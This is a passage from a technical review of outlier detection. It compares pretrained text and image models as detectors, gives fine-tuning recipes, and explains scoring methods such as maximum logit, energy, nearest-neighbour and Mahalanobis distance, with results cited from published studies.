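This experiment is weaker evidence for pretraining than the one with photographs. The network was pretrained on the benchmark's own training sequences and unlabelled validation sequences, so it was not a foundation model. The validation sequences include 60 classes of outliers, so the network saw outliers during pretraining, although not the ones in the test. Fort and colleagues also used the validation outliers to choose which saved version of the network to test. The test classes stayed separate, so 77.5% is a fair estimate for new bacteria, but the method needed outliers to reach it. They changed the architecture and the pretraining together and did not train a transformer from scratch for comparison,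 so some of the 12.7-point gain may come from the architecture.

### Text classifiers before and after pretraining

The evidence from text came first. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The outliers were text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts, image captions and sentences from a translation dataset. They used maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score for detecting outliers, and did not train the classifiers on any outliers.

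The older classifiers included a bag-of-words model (which only counts words), LSTMs (which read a text one word at a time) and convolutional networks. Some used word vectors from word2vec or GloVe, which learn a vector for each word from a large collection of text. The newer classifiers were BERT and related models, including RoBERTa, which has a similar design but more pretraining data, and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT.

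| Classifier | Pretrained part | Mean AUROC | Reviews flagged when catching 95% of outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | none | 54.2% | 88.4% |
| LSTM with word2vec | word vectors | 49.3% | 92.2% |
| LSTM with GloVe | word vectors | 60.4% | 85.4% |
| Convolutional with GloVe | word vectors | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| DistilBERT | whole network | 83.1% | 42.5% |
| BERT Base | whole network | 88.1% | 33.0% |
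| BERT Large | whole network | 88.4% | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa | whole network | 88.7% | 43.0% |

Several of the older classifiers did no better than guessing on average, and some did much worse on particular outlier sets. The bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 17% on newsgroup posts, so it was usually more confident about a post on motorcycles or computer hardware than about a film review. Every pretrained transformer scored at least 80% on every outlier set.

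The amount of pretraining text can't explain this difference. GloVe learned from about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT from about 3 billion, yet BERT detected outliers much better. One difference is that BERT's pretraining includes the layers that combine words, while GloVe supplies only a fixed vector for each word and the network that combines them starts from scratch. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the text and the task of predicting hidden words may also help, but they leave the cause open. Model size made little difference in their test; BERT Large beat BERT Base by 0.3 points.

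The same pretrained models were also more robust to covariate shift. For example, a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another in telephone conversations was just as accurate on letters and face-to-face conversations. That advantage may not extend to noisy data. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found that pretrained transformers were less robust than older models when part of the data was noisy. Their study is about robustness, so it doesn't contradict the results on detecting outliers.

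### Large language models as detectors

Later studies tested much larger models. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) used LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The researchers first tested the models without any training beyond pretraining. For each text, they measured how far the vector that the model computes at the last token was from the vectors of in-distribution examples. They used either Mahalanobis distance or cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

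For far outliers, the in-distribution data were film reviews or newsgroup posts and the outliers came from other datasets. For near outliers, Liu and colleagues used CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant sorted by what the user wants. Within banking, for instance, half of the request types were in-distribution and the others were outliers, so a detector might have to accept a request to transfer money and flag a question about the account balance. The AUROCs with cosine distance were:

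| In-distribution data | 7 billion | 13 billion | 30 billion | 65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (far outliers) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Newsgroup posts (far outliers) | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Banking requests (near outliers) | 89.1% | 90.3% | 91.0% | 95.6% |
| Travel requests (near outliers) | 88.7% | 92.2% | 92.8% | 97.6% |

Larger pretrained transformers therefore also detect outliers in text well, and they needed no fine-tuning to detect far outliers. Size hardly mattered between the two BERT models, but among the larger models it made a clear difference for near outliers. On travel requests, the largest model accepted 7.6% of the outliers at the usual 95% threshold, while the smallest accepted 73.8%.

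Liu and colleagues found that the smallest LLaMA, once fine-tuned, detected out-of-distribution requests about as well as the largest model without fine-tuning. They trained it to write the name of the correct class after each request, which raised its AUROC with cosine distance to 96.4% on banking and 97.8% on travel. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same banking requests, reached only 82.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 79.3% with cosine distance.

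MSP, the score that Hendrycks and colleagues had used, worked poorly on the models without fine-tuning. With newsgroup posts as the in-distribution data, its AUROC ranged from 44% to 62%, while the distances gave nearly 100% on the same texts. A language model has no classification layer, so Liu and colleagues used the probability of the first token of each class name. Those probabilities mean little if the model hasn't learned to answer with class names. Fine-tuning raised the smallest model's MSP AUROC from 44% to 96%.

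They attribute LLaMA's advantage over RoBERTa to the directions of the vectors. RoBERTa's vectors for different requests point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99, while LLaMA's average is about 0.5. This can explain why cosine distance works better with LLaMA, but it doesn't fully explain the gap with Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how widely the features vary in each direction.

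Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use a different score, which needs no class labels. A language model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The score compares this probability under the pretrained model with the probability under the same model after fine-tuning on in-distribution text:

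$$S(x)=\frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

A high score indicates an outlier. Suppose a model fine-tuned on legal documents gives a contract a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, up from 10⁻⁶⁰ before fine-tuning. The ratio of the earlier probability to the later one is 10⁻¹⁰, so the contract counts as in-distribution. A short recipe might have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under both models, so its ratio is 1 and the detector flags it. Raw probability would rank them wrongly, because the recipe is more probable than the contract under both models.

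This problem is common because the probability of a longer text is the product of more numbers below one. With newsgroup posts as the in-distribution data and much shorter film-review sentences as outliers, the raw probability from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.8%, meaning that in almost every pair of a post and an outlier, the outlier received the higher probability. The ratio had an AUROC of 100%.

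The method explicitly uses pretraining as a substitute for outlier data. In theory, the best possible detector would divide a text's probability among outliers by its probability among in-distribution texts. The first probability is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a pretrained model's estimate of how probable the text is in human language generally. An earlier study had tried the same ratio with the much smaller GPT-2 and found it worse than another method. With Llama 2, the ratio did better than that method on all three near-outlier datasets that Zhang and colleagues tested.

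Class labels can still help more than a larger model. On CLINC150, the ratio reached an AUROC of 91.7% with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 91.5% with the 13-billion-parameter version. A 2021 method that applies Mahalanobis distance to a smaller transformer and uses the labels of the 150 classes reached 98.2%. On the other two datasets, which have far fewer classes, the ratio scored above 99%, and neither method led by more than two points.

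The ratio also depends on outliers being ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues tested it on spam after fine-tuning only on legitimate messages. On the Enron collection of emails, it reached 99.1%, against 72.1% for raw probability. On text messages, raw probability did better, at 96.0% against 86.6% for the ratio, and the larger model's ratio reached only 81.0%. The researchers point out that spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. A pretrained model also assigns low probability to such text, so it is a poor stand-in for this kind of outlier.

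Short questions are another hard case. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. Asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, it divided 30 states by 50 and answered 30. The ratio for the question alone separated competition mathematics problems from questions about encyclopedia articles with an AUROC of only 21%. When MetaMath wrote an answer and the researchers scored that answer given the question, the AUROC rose to 74%. For a legal model on the same outliers, this score gave 39%, while scoring the answer by itself gave 91%. Someone building a detector would need some example outliers to find out which score works for a given model.

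These two studies used language models from 2023, and current models may do better. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues still describe very large foundation models as limited by their training data and prone to confident errors on rare cases and shifted inputs. Language models can also supply outliers for training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used them to write artificial outliers for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. Across nine pairs of in-distribution and outlier datasets, their method had much lower false positive rates than the baselines, reaching zero in some cases. The method removes the need to collect outliers, but the detector still trains on synthetic ones.

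## Choosing a pretrained model and fine-tuning it

Two networks can classify photographs equally well and still differ widely as outlier detectors. ConvNeXtV2-T, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and DeiT3-B/16, trained on ImageNet-1k alone, both reach 85.1% accuracy on ImageNet-1k. With the same detection score, the same outliers, and a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, ConvNeXtV2-T accepts 28.6% of the outliers and DeiT3-B/16 accepts 46.7%. These rates come from *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), which tested 44 public ImageNet classifiers on the five outlier sets of OpenOOD.

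### The same network with and without ImageNet-21k

Ten of the networks that Müller and Hein tested come in two versions, one pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, the other trained only on ImageNet-1k. Fort and colleagues' comparison did not include such pairs. The table gives the FPR95 of each version, using Mahalanobis distance on features rescaled to the same length. T, S, B and L stand for tiny, small, base and large.

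| Network | Design | Five sets, with ImageNet-21k | Five sets, without | NINCO, with ImageNet-21k | NINCO, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 31.7% | 49.2% | 44.6% | 63.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 28.3% | 48.0% | 35.7% | 61.3% |
| DeiT3-S/16 | transformer | 42.4% | 46.5% | 50.8% | 53.5% |
| DeiT3-B/16 | transformer | 32.5% | 46.7% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| DeiT3-L/16 | transformer | 30.1% | 39.7% | 33.9% | 50.4% |
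| SwinV2-B | transformer with local attention | 26.7% | 40.1% | 31.3% | 52.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 24.3% | 44.6% | 28.8% | 50.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | convolutional | 28.6% | 44.4% | 32.8% | 52.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | convolutional | 21.0% | 37.5% | 22.4% | 44.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | convolutional | 18.8% | 36.2% | 18.4% | 43.0% |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped in all ten pairs, by an average of 15 points on the five sets and 19 points on NINCO. MSP also improved in nine of the ten pairs, so the benefit is not limited to Mahalanobis distance. The exception, the small DeiT3, did slightly worse with MSP and gained the least with Mahalanobis distance.

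ImageNet-21k overlaps with SSB-hard, one of the five sets, but this can't by itself explain the improvement, because the gap is larger on NINCO, which takes most of its classes from other collections. The pairs are still not a controlled experiment, because they are public models and the two versions may differ in other training settings.

Pretraining also mattered more than size. The tiny ConvNeXtV2 pretrained on ImageNet-21k accepted fewer outliers than the large one without that pretraining (28.6% against 36.2%), although the large one was a point more accurate. Among networks with the same pretraining, the larger ones generally did better. At the contamination rates Bitterwolf and colleagues found, even a perfect detector would average about 14% on these five sets, so the ConvNeXtV2 results are closer to the best possible result than they look.

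These results do not support choosing a transformer for its architecture. Among the base-size networks in the table, the convolutional ConvNeXtV2-B had the lowest FPR95, with and without ImageNet-21k. EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, had the lowest average of all 44 networks (17.7%), but ConvNeXtV2-L did slightly better on NINCO (18.4% against 18.6%). The poor results of the convolutional BiT networks in Fort and colleagues' experiment therefore do not extend to newer convolutional designs.

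Pretraining on ImageNet-21k doesn't guarantee a good detector either. MLP-Mixer had this pretraining and nearly matched ViT-B/16 in the CIFAR test, but here it accepted 52.5% of the outliers, more than any other network in the table. Results also vary with the training recipe, even when the architecture is the same. Müller and Hein tested four versions of ViT-B/16, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and their average FPR95 ranged from 27.5% to 38.2%.

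### How fine-tuning can spoil a detector

An earlier study, *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024), shows that even small differences in the training recipe can matter. It tested 296 vision transformers on NINCO and on the 17 unit tests. Of the models, 222 came from a public collection of two designs trained many times, on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, with different settings. The other 74 came from a CLIP model that another team had fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k in many ways, and included a few made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models.

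The learning rate in fine-tuning and the weight decay in pretraining turned out to be especially important. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training, which discourages the network from fitting its training images too closely. In the collection of 222 models, the learning rate was either 0.01 or 0.03, and the weight decay was either 0.1 or 0.03.

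Fine-tuning one ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.03 gave similar accuracy, 84.5% and 83.9%. With Mahalanobis distance, the two models also accepted similar shares of NINCO outliers, 31.9% and 34.1%. On the unit tests, however, the model trained at 0.01 accepted almost none of the images, while the one trained at 0.03 accepted 48.1% and failed 14 of the 17 tests.

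The same pattern holds across the 54 versions of ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21k pretraining. The table shows how many versions passed every unit test with Mahalanobis distance, and the range of FPR95 in each group.

| Weight decay in pretraining | Learning rate in fine-tuning | Versions | Passed all 17 unit tests | FPR95 on unit tests | FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14 | 13 | 0% to 1% | 28.5% to 41.9% |
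| 0.1 | 0.03 | 14 | 0 | 27.5% to 83.1% | 30.9% to 47.2% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 13 | 5 | 0% to 57.0% | 29.6% to 51.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 13 | 0 | 32.1% to 77.7% | 31.6% to 52.3% |

None of the 27 versions with the higher learning rate passed every unit test. Versions with the lower rate almost always did when the weight decay had been 0.1, but often failed at least one test when it had been 0.03. Testing on NINCO alone would not have exposed the problem, since one of the three versions with an FPR95 below 30% on NINCO accepted 36.1% of the unit-test images.

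Müller and Hein hypothesize that stronger weight decay arranges the features in a way that suits Mahalanobis distance, and that a low learning rate preserves this arrangement. The results do show that the weakness comes from the combination of network and score. With the same 54 versions, using the largest logit as the score gave an FPR95 of at most 2.3% on the unit tests. It did worse on NINCO, accepting 43% to 62% of the outliers.

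Their recommended recipe follows from these results:

1. Take models pretrained on ImageNet-21k with the larger weight decay.
2. Among these, choose the one with the highest validation accuracy in pretraining.
3. Fine-tune it with the small learning rate.
4. Use Mahalanobis distance as the score.

Once weight decay and learning rate were right, pretraining accuracy predicted the NINCO result well, with a rank correlation of −0.72 (the higher the accuracy, the fewer outliers accepted). The model collection's creators had advised choosing the model with the highest pretraining accuracy, without the condition on weight decay. But one of the most accurate models had a weight decay of 0.03 and failed at least 12 unit tests at either learning rate, so weight decay needs to be checked before accuracy is compared.

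Few models trained without ImageNet-21k did well on both tests. Among the transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k, stronger augmentation (larger random changes to the training images) improved both accuracy and the NINCO results. But when Mahalanobis distance was used as the score, some of the most accurate of these transformers still accepted more than 65% of the unit-test images as in-distribution.

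### CLIP models need a different score

The recipe did not work for the CLIP models, which commonly accepted more than 90% of the outliers with Mahalanobis distance and similar scores. Using the largest logit as the score worked better, and many of the CLIP models then accepted none of the unit-test images. But the CLIP models were often only slightly better than transformers trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models brought no consistent improvement.

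Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP's training objective is the cause. CLIP learns to match images and captions by the angle between their vectors, so their lengths play no direct part in training, but Mahalanobis distance depends on both length and angle.

Their later results fit this explanation. In the 2025 study, a CLIP-pretrained vision transformer failed 14 of the 17 unit tests with ordinary Mahalanobis distance and none after its feature vectors were rescaled to the same length. On the five OpenOOD sets, rescaling lowered the FPR95 of a base-size CLIP transformer from 43.2% to 28.1%, close to the ViT-B/16's result in the first table. The CLIP model was also trained on about 12,000 ImageNet classes between CLIP pretraining and ImageNet-1k fine-tuning, so some of its advantage over the 2024 models may come from those labels. A poor result with one score is therefore not enough reason to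 reject a pretrained model.

### Whether to fine-tune at all

A detector can also use a pretrained network without further training. The builder passes the in-distribution training images through the frozen network, stores their features, and measures how far each new image's features lie from them.

Müller and Hein tried this with the 27 pretrained networks behind the 54 versions above. Before fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance accepted 38.6% to 86.8% of the NINCO outliers, depending on the network. Fine-tuning improved every network on NINCO at both learning rates, and the lower rate took the best frozen network from 38.6% to 29.4%. Every frozen network failed at least 11 of the 17 unit tests. Fine-tuning at the lower rate reduced the share of unit-test images accepted for every network, but the higher rate made four worse.

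DINOv2 gave a different result. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a pilot study of six frozen base-size vision transformers, using ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution data. DINO, DINOv2 and MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, were trained on images without labels. OpenAI's CLIP, an open reproduction of it, and SigLIP, a related model, were trained on images with captions. The researchers scored the first three models by nearest neighbours, meaning the distance from a test image to similar training images in feature space. For the other three, they tried four scores and reported the best.

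Frozen DINOv2 had an average FPR95 of 29.3% on iNaturalist plants, two sets of scene photographs (SUN and Places) and Textures, compared with 54.2% for SigLIP. On the harder ImageNet-O and NINCO sets, the figures were 8.9% for DINOv2 and 77.2% for SigLIP. Zhao and colleagues suggest that captions describe an image only as a whole, so training on them does little to make CLIP keep the details that separate similar classes. DINOv2's training includes predicting hidden patches, which depends on detail.

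A second test supports that explanation. The researchers used 1,000 classes from Open Images as in-distribution data and closely related classes as outliers. DINOv2 with nearest neighbours wrongly accepted 17.2% of the outliers as in-distribution, compared with 29.9% for the best CLIP-based method. When the outliers came from 1,000 random other classes, the rates were much closer, at 8.2% and 9.9%.

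The 8.9% figure on the hardest sets needs independent confirmation. If it is the average of the two sets, DINOv2 accepted at most 17.8% of the NINCO outliers, fewer than any of the 44 networks that Müller and Hein tested, all trained on ImageNet-1k. ImageNet-O also contains many in-distribution images, so under the assumption used earlier, a perfect detector should accept about 19% of it.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned every layer of DINOv2 on ImageNet-1k in the ordinary way and tested it again with nearest neighbours.

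| | Frozen DINOv2 | Fine-tuned DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Places | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| SUN | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| Textures | 35.3% | 28.0% |
| Average FPR95 | 29.3% | 28.3% |
| Average AUROC | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-1k | 81.7% | 86.0% |

Fine-tuning the foundation model raised accuracy by more than four points but made little overall difference to detection. Detection got worse on three of the four test sets, though by half a point or less on two of them, and the average FPR95 improved slightly because of Textures. The paper concludes that fine-tuning harms detection, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

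The two studies used different pretrained models, scores and outliers, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that fine-tuning helps most when the pretrained features separate the task's classes poorly. The ImageNet-21k networks fit this pattern, since the ones that did worst when frozen improved most on NINCO with fine-tuning. Neither study compares frozen DINOv2 with an ImageNet-21k network on the same outliers and with the same score, so they don't show which is the better starting point.

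### A mixture of experts for large sets of classes

Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning has trouble with ImageNet-1k because one network must draw boundaries around 1,000 classes at once. Their alternative divides the classes among several specialists, called experts:

1. They group the classes by meaning, using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. They then adjust the groups so that classes with similar DINOv2 features end up together.
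2. They copy the last block of the vision transformer once for each group. Each copy is an expert.
3. A small added layer, the router, reads the summary vector of an image and sends the image to one expert.
4. Each expert learns to recognise the classes in its own group, plus one extra class for everything else.

The extra class trains each expert to reject images from outside its group without using any real outliers. An expert on dogs, for example, might train on vehicles from ImageNet-1k labeled "everything else". Half of each expert's training images come from its own group and half from the others.

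The researchers combine this with a modified version of mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels. Ordinary mixup can fill the space between classes, where outliers might lie. The modified version blends images less if the network already recognises their class well. An extra term in the training loss stops the feature vectors from growing longer.

With DINOv2 and nearest neighbours, the experts alone reduced the average FPR95 from 29.3% to 22.6%, the modified mixup alone to 23.9%, and the two together to 17.0%. Without the limit on feature length, mixup gave 30.4%, slightly worse than the frozen model. The full method had an accuracy of 86.4%, so detection improved without a loss of accuracy. Applied to CLIP, the full method reached an FPR95 of 20.0%, against 23.0% for the best earlier CLIP-based method in the comparison.

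The researchers compared different numbers of experts on the same four outlier sets used for the main result. Reusing these sets probably made little difference, since seven, eight and nine experts performed almost equally well. The choice of outlier sets is a bigger concern. On Places, the method reduced the share of accepted images from 42.8% to 24.3%, yet Bitterwolf and colleagues estimated that about 60% of the Places images contain an object from ImageNet-1k. If the two studies used similar images, the new detector must reject more than half of the images that contain such an object. That helps someone who wants unfamiliar scenes flagged, but not someone who wants familiar objects recognised wherever they appear. Results on NINCO would be easier to interpret.

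### Whether a more accurate classifier detects outliers better

Builders usually choose the most accurate classifier they can run, and several earlier studies reported that more accurate classifiers also detect outliers better. This could be partly because classifiers tend to be unsure about images they get wrong, which makes those images easy to confuse with outliers when using a confidence score such as MSP. A more accurate classifier gets fewer images wrong.

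Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured this effect in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, a study of 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet-1k but each with a different method. They tested each version with 21 scores on eight outlier sets, including NINCO, handwritten digits and the unit tests. MSP separated outliers from correctly classified photographs with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified photographs with an AUROC of only 67.7%. For nearest neighbours, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. Accuracy should therefore matter more for MSP than for a score based on distances.

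Averaged over all the scores, detection improved with accuracy only up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below that point, −0.08 above it, and 0.04 over all the models. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but a correlation of −0.08 is so weak that accuracy above 76.2% barely predicts detection on average. The rise is also hard to attribute to accuracy itself, because most of the less accurate models had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network and may affect outlier detection in other ways.

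The effect on particular scores can be much larger than the average. SCALE and ReAct, two scores that adjust unusually large feature values, worked best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50 but lost much of their advantage with newer training methods. The combination of training method and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either alone. Only the type of outlier explained more, at 34%.

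Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found the same problem in torchvision, a widely used software library, where newer versions of the pretrained networks are more accurate than the old ones but significantly worse at detecting outliers. They traced the drop to some of the image augmentations in the newer training recipes, through their effect on the largest logits. They propose one correction for use during training and another for models already trained, and report that both improve detection while keeping accuracy high. Krumpl and colleagues similarly found that strong augmentation such as mixup compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so in-distribution images and outliers overlap more.

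The ResNet-50 study covers only one convolutional architecture, although a preliminary check with vision transformers reportedly confirmed its main findings. Müller and Hein's 2025 results for four versions of ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k are consistent with the study. The most accurate version (85.1%) had the highest FPR95 (38.2%), and the least accurate (81.8%) had the lowest (27.5%).

Among networks that differ in size and pretraining, the most accurate are often the best at detecting outliers. EVA02-L had both the highest accuracy and the lowest average FPR95 of the 44 networks. But larger networks and more pretraining data improve both accuracy and detection, so this doesn't show that raising a given network's accuracy will help it detect outliers.

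### A checklist for choosing and fine-tuning

The evidence supports the following order of steps for photographs of everyday objects, animals and scenes. A narrow domain such as X-rays may need a model pretrained on similar images.

1. Shortlist two or three networks with broad pretraining. Include one pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k, a convolutional network such as ConvNeXtV2, and DINOv2. Prefer the largest versions that the system can run.
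2. Set the minimum accuracy that the task requires and drop any network that can't reach it. Don't use accuracy to rank the others.
3. Measure each frozen network with a distance-based score before fine-tuning it, so that any harm from fine-tuning will be visible.
4. Fine-tune with at least two learning rates and keep every version. The values 0.01 and 0.03 apply to one training setup, so other setups need their own range. Be cautious with mixup and other strong augmentation.
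5. Run the unit tests on each version with each score under consideration. Reject combinations that fail, but try another score before rejecting the network.
6. Compare the remaining combinations on near outliers set aside for this purpose. Choose the network and the score together.
7. Test the chosen combination once on outliers that played no part in the earlier steps, and record the result for each outlier class.

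## Turning features and logits into an outlier score

The same network can detect outliers well with one score and poorly with another. Müller and Hein tested SwinV2-B, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, on the NINCO outliers. At the usual 95% threshold, it accepted 58.2% of them with Mahalanobis distance, 38.6% with the largest logit, and 31.3% with Mahalanobis distance on rescaled features. None of these scores needs outlier data. All three use the logits or features of a trained classifier, and the two Mahalanobis scores also use the features of its training images.

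### Scores from the logits

MSP ignores the overall size of the logits, but the maximum logit keeps that information:

$$S(x)=\max_c z_c(x)$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 score 4, and logits of 10, 7 and 6 score 10, although both have the same MSP.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposes the maximum logit as an outlier score for classifiers with many classes. Softmax splits probability between similar classes. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets a logit of 10 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for the other 998 ImageNet classes. Its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is just under 50%, although the network clearly recognises a dog. Its maximum logit is 10, the same as if only one breed had scored highly.

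The maximum logit also loses information, because it leaves out the logits of all other classes. With a CLIP model, Liang and colleagues observed that outliers tend to have a lower top logit and higher logits for the remaining classes. Their score, LogitGap, subtracts the average of the next-largest logits from the largest. They prove that it accepts no more outliers than MSP, but only when the softmax divides the logits by a "temperature" above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, the temperature must exceed 1,998, but MSP normally uses 1, so the case for LogitGap rests on experiments.

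The energy score combines all the logits without turning them into probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, with the sign chosen so that higher means more in-distribution, as

$$S(x)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k(x)}$$

An image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has an energy score of 4.07, and one with logits of 10, 7 and 6 has a score of 10.07. Both have the same MSP, because its logarithm is the maximum logit minus the energy score, which is −0.07 in each case. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on an image of a house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

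The energy score lowered that classifier's average FPR95 over six outlier sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose by only one point, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number sets.

The training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy score without changing its loss. Training therefore doesn't directly control the energy score, which leaves a gap in Liu and colleagues' argument. They argue that energy follows how common an input is in the training data, because training raises the correct logit on training images.

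The results for large networks vary as this would suggest. Müller and Hein compared ten pairs of networks, with one version in each pair pretrained on ImageNet-21k and the other trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Energy accepted fewer outliers than MSP in all ten pretrained versions, but more in seven of the ten others. The worst case was ConvNeXt-B, which accepted 90.9% of the outliers with energy, 70.2% with the maximum logit and 61.4% with MSP.

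### Distance to the nearest training images

Feature-based scores compare a new image with the training images. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the k-th closest one, after dividing every feature vector by its length:

$$S(x)=-\left\|\hat h(x)-\hat h_{(k)}\right\|,\qquad \hat h=\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Here h(x) is the feature vector of the new image and ĥ₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest rescaled training vector. The method assumes only that in-distribution images have feature vectors close to those of training images. It needs no class labels, so it also works with a frozen network that has never had a classification layer. Zhao and colleagues used it with one such network, DINOv2.

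The nearest-neighbour detector has to store the training features, which means over 900 million numbers for ImageNet-1k and a network with 768 features. A more serious weakness is that its score treats all directions in feature space alike, even though a small shift that is normal in a direction where training images vary widely can be very unusual in one where they hardly vary. On all 44 ImageNet classifiers that Müller and Hein tested, nearest neighbours accepted more outliers than the best version of Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for these differences in variation.

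### Mahalanobis distance by hand

Mahalanobis distance divides the squared difference in each direction by the variance of the training features in that direction. With μ_c for the mean feature vector of class c and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how widely the features vary and how they vary together, the distance to a class and the resulting score are

$$d_c(x)=(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c),\qquad S(x)=-\min_c d_c(x)$$

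Strictly, d_c is a squared distance. Papers usually leave out the square root, which would not change the ranking.

Take a network with two features and a class whose mean is (0, 0). The class varies widely in the first feature, with a variance of 4, and little in the second, with a variance of 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are

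$$\frac{2^2}{4}+\frac{0^2}{0.25}=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0^2}{4}+\frac{2^2}{0.25}=16$$

The first point is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four. A threshold of 9 would accept the first and flag the second.

In practice, all classes share one covariance matrix. To estimate it, one subtracts the class mean from each training feature vector and computes the covariance of the pooled results. For a network with 1,024 features, the matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, far too many to estimate separately for each class from the roughly 1,200 images per class in ImageNet-1k. The method therefore assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, a multidimensional bell curve, with the same shape and width for every class.

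### Subtracting the distance to one global Gaussian

Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from every direction, including those that have nothing to do with the classes. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting a second distance, d₀, to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features without their labels:

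$$S(x)=-\min_c\left(d_c(x)-d_0(x)\right)$$

They call this relative Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the example now has three equally common classes with means (0, −6), (0, 0) and (0, 6), each with the same variances as before. The global mean is (0, 0). The global variance of the first feature is still 4, because all three classes have the same mean for it. The global variance of the second is 24.25, which is the variance within each class, 0.25, plus the variance of the class means, 24.

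| Point | Distance to nearest class | Distance to global Gaussian | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 0.2 | 15.8 |

The subtraction removes the contribution of the first feature, which varies the same way in every class, and keeps almost all of the contribution of the second, which separates the classes.

This matters more with many features. Suppose the network has 1,000 more directions like the first. Each adds about 1 to an ordinary image's distance, but the total varies from image to image with a standard deviation of about 45. An outlier that differs by 16 in one direction is hard to detect against that variation. Ren and colleagues simulated outliers that differed in only one direction. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 83%, and the relative version had an AUROC of 100%.

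Near outliers are the most likely to differ in only a few directions. Ren and colleagues checked this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as outliers. The outliers were farther from the training classes than in-distribution images were in the 120 directions with the greatest variance, but not in the rest. Far outliers usually differ in many directions, so plain Mahalanobis distance can detect them.

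Fine-tuning largely removes the advantage that the relative version has on frozen networks.

| Network | In-distribution data and outliers | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no pretraining | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| ViT-B/16, frozen | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| CLIP, frozen | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% |
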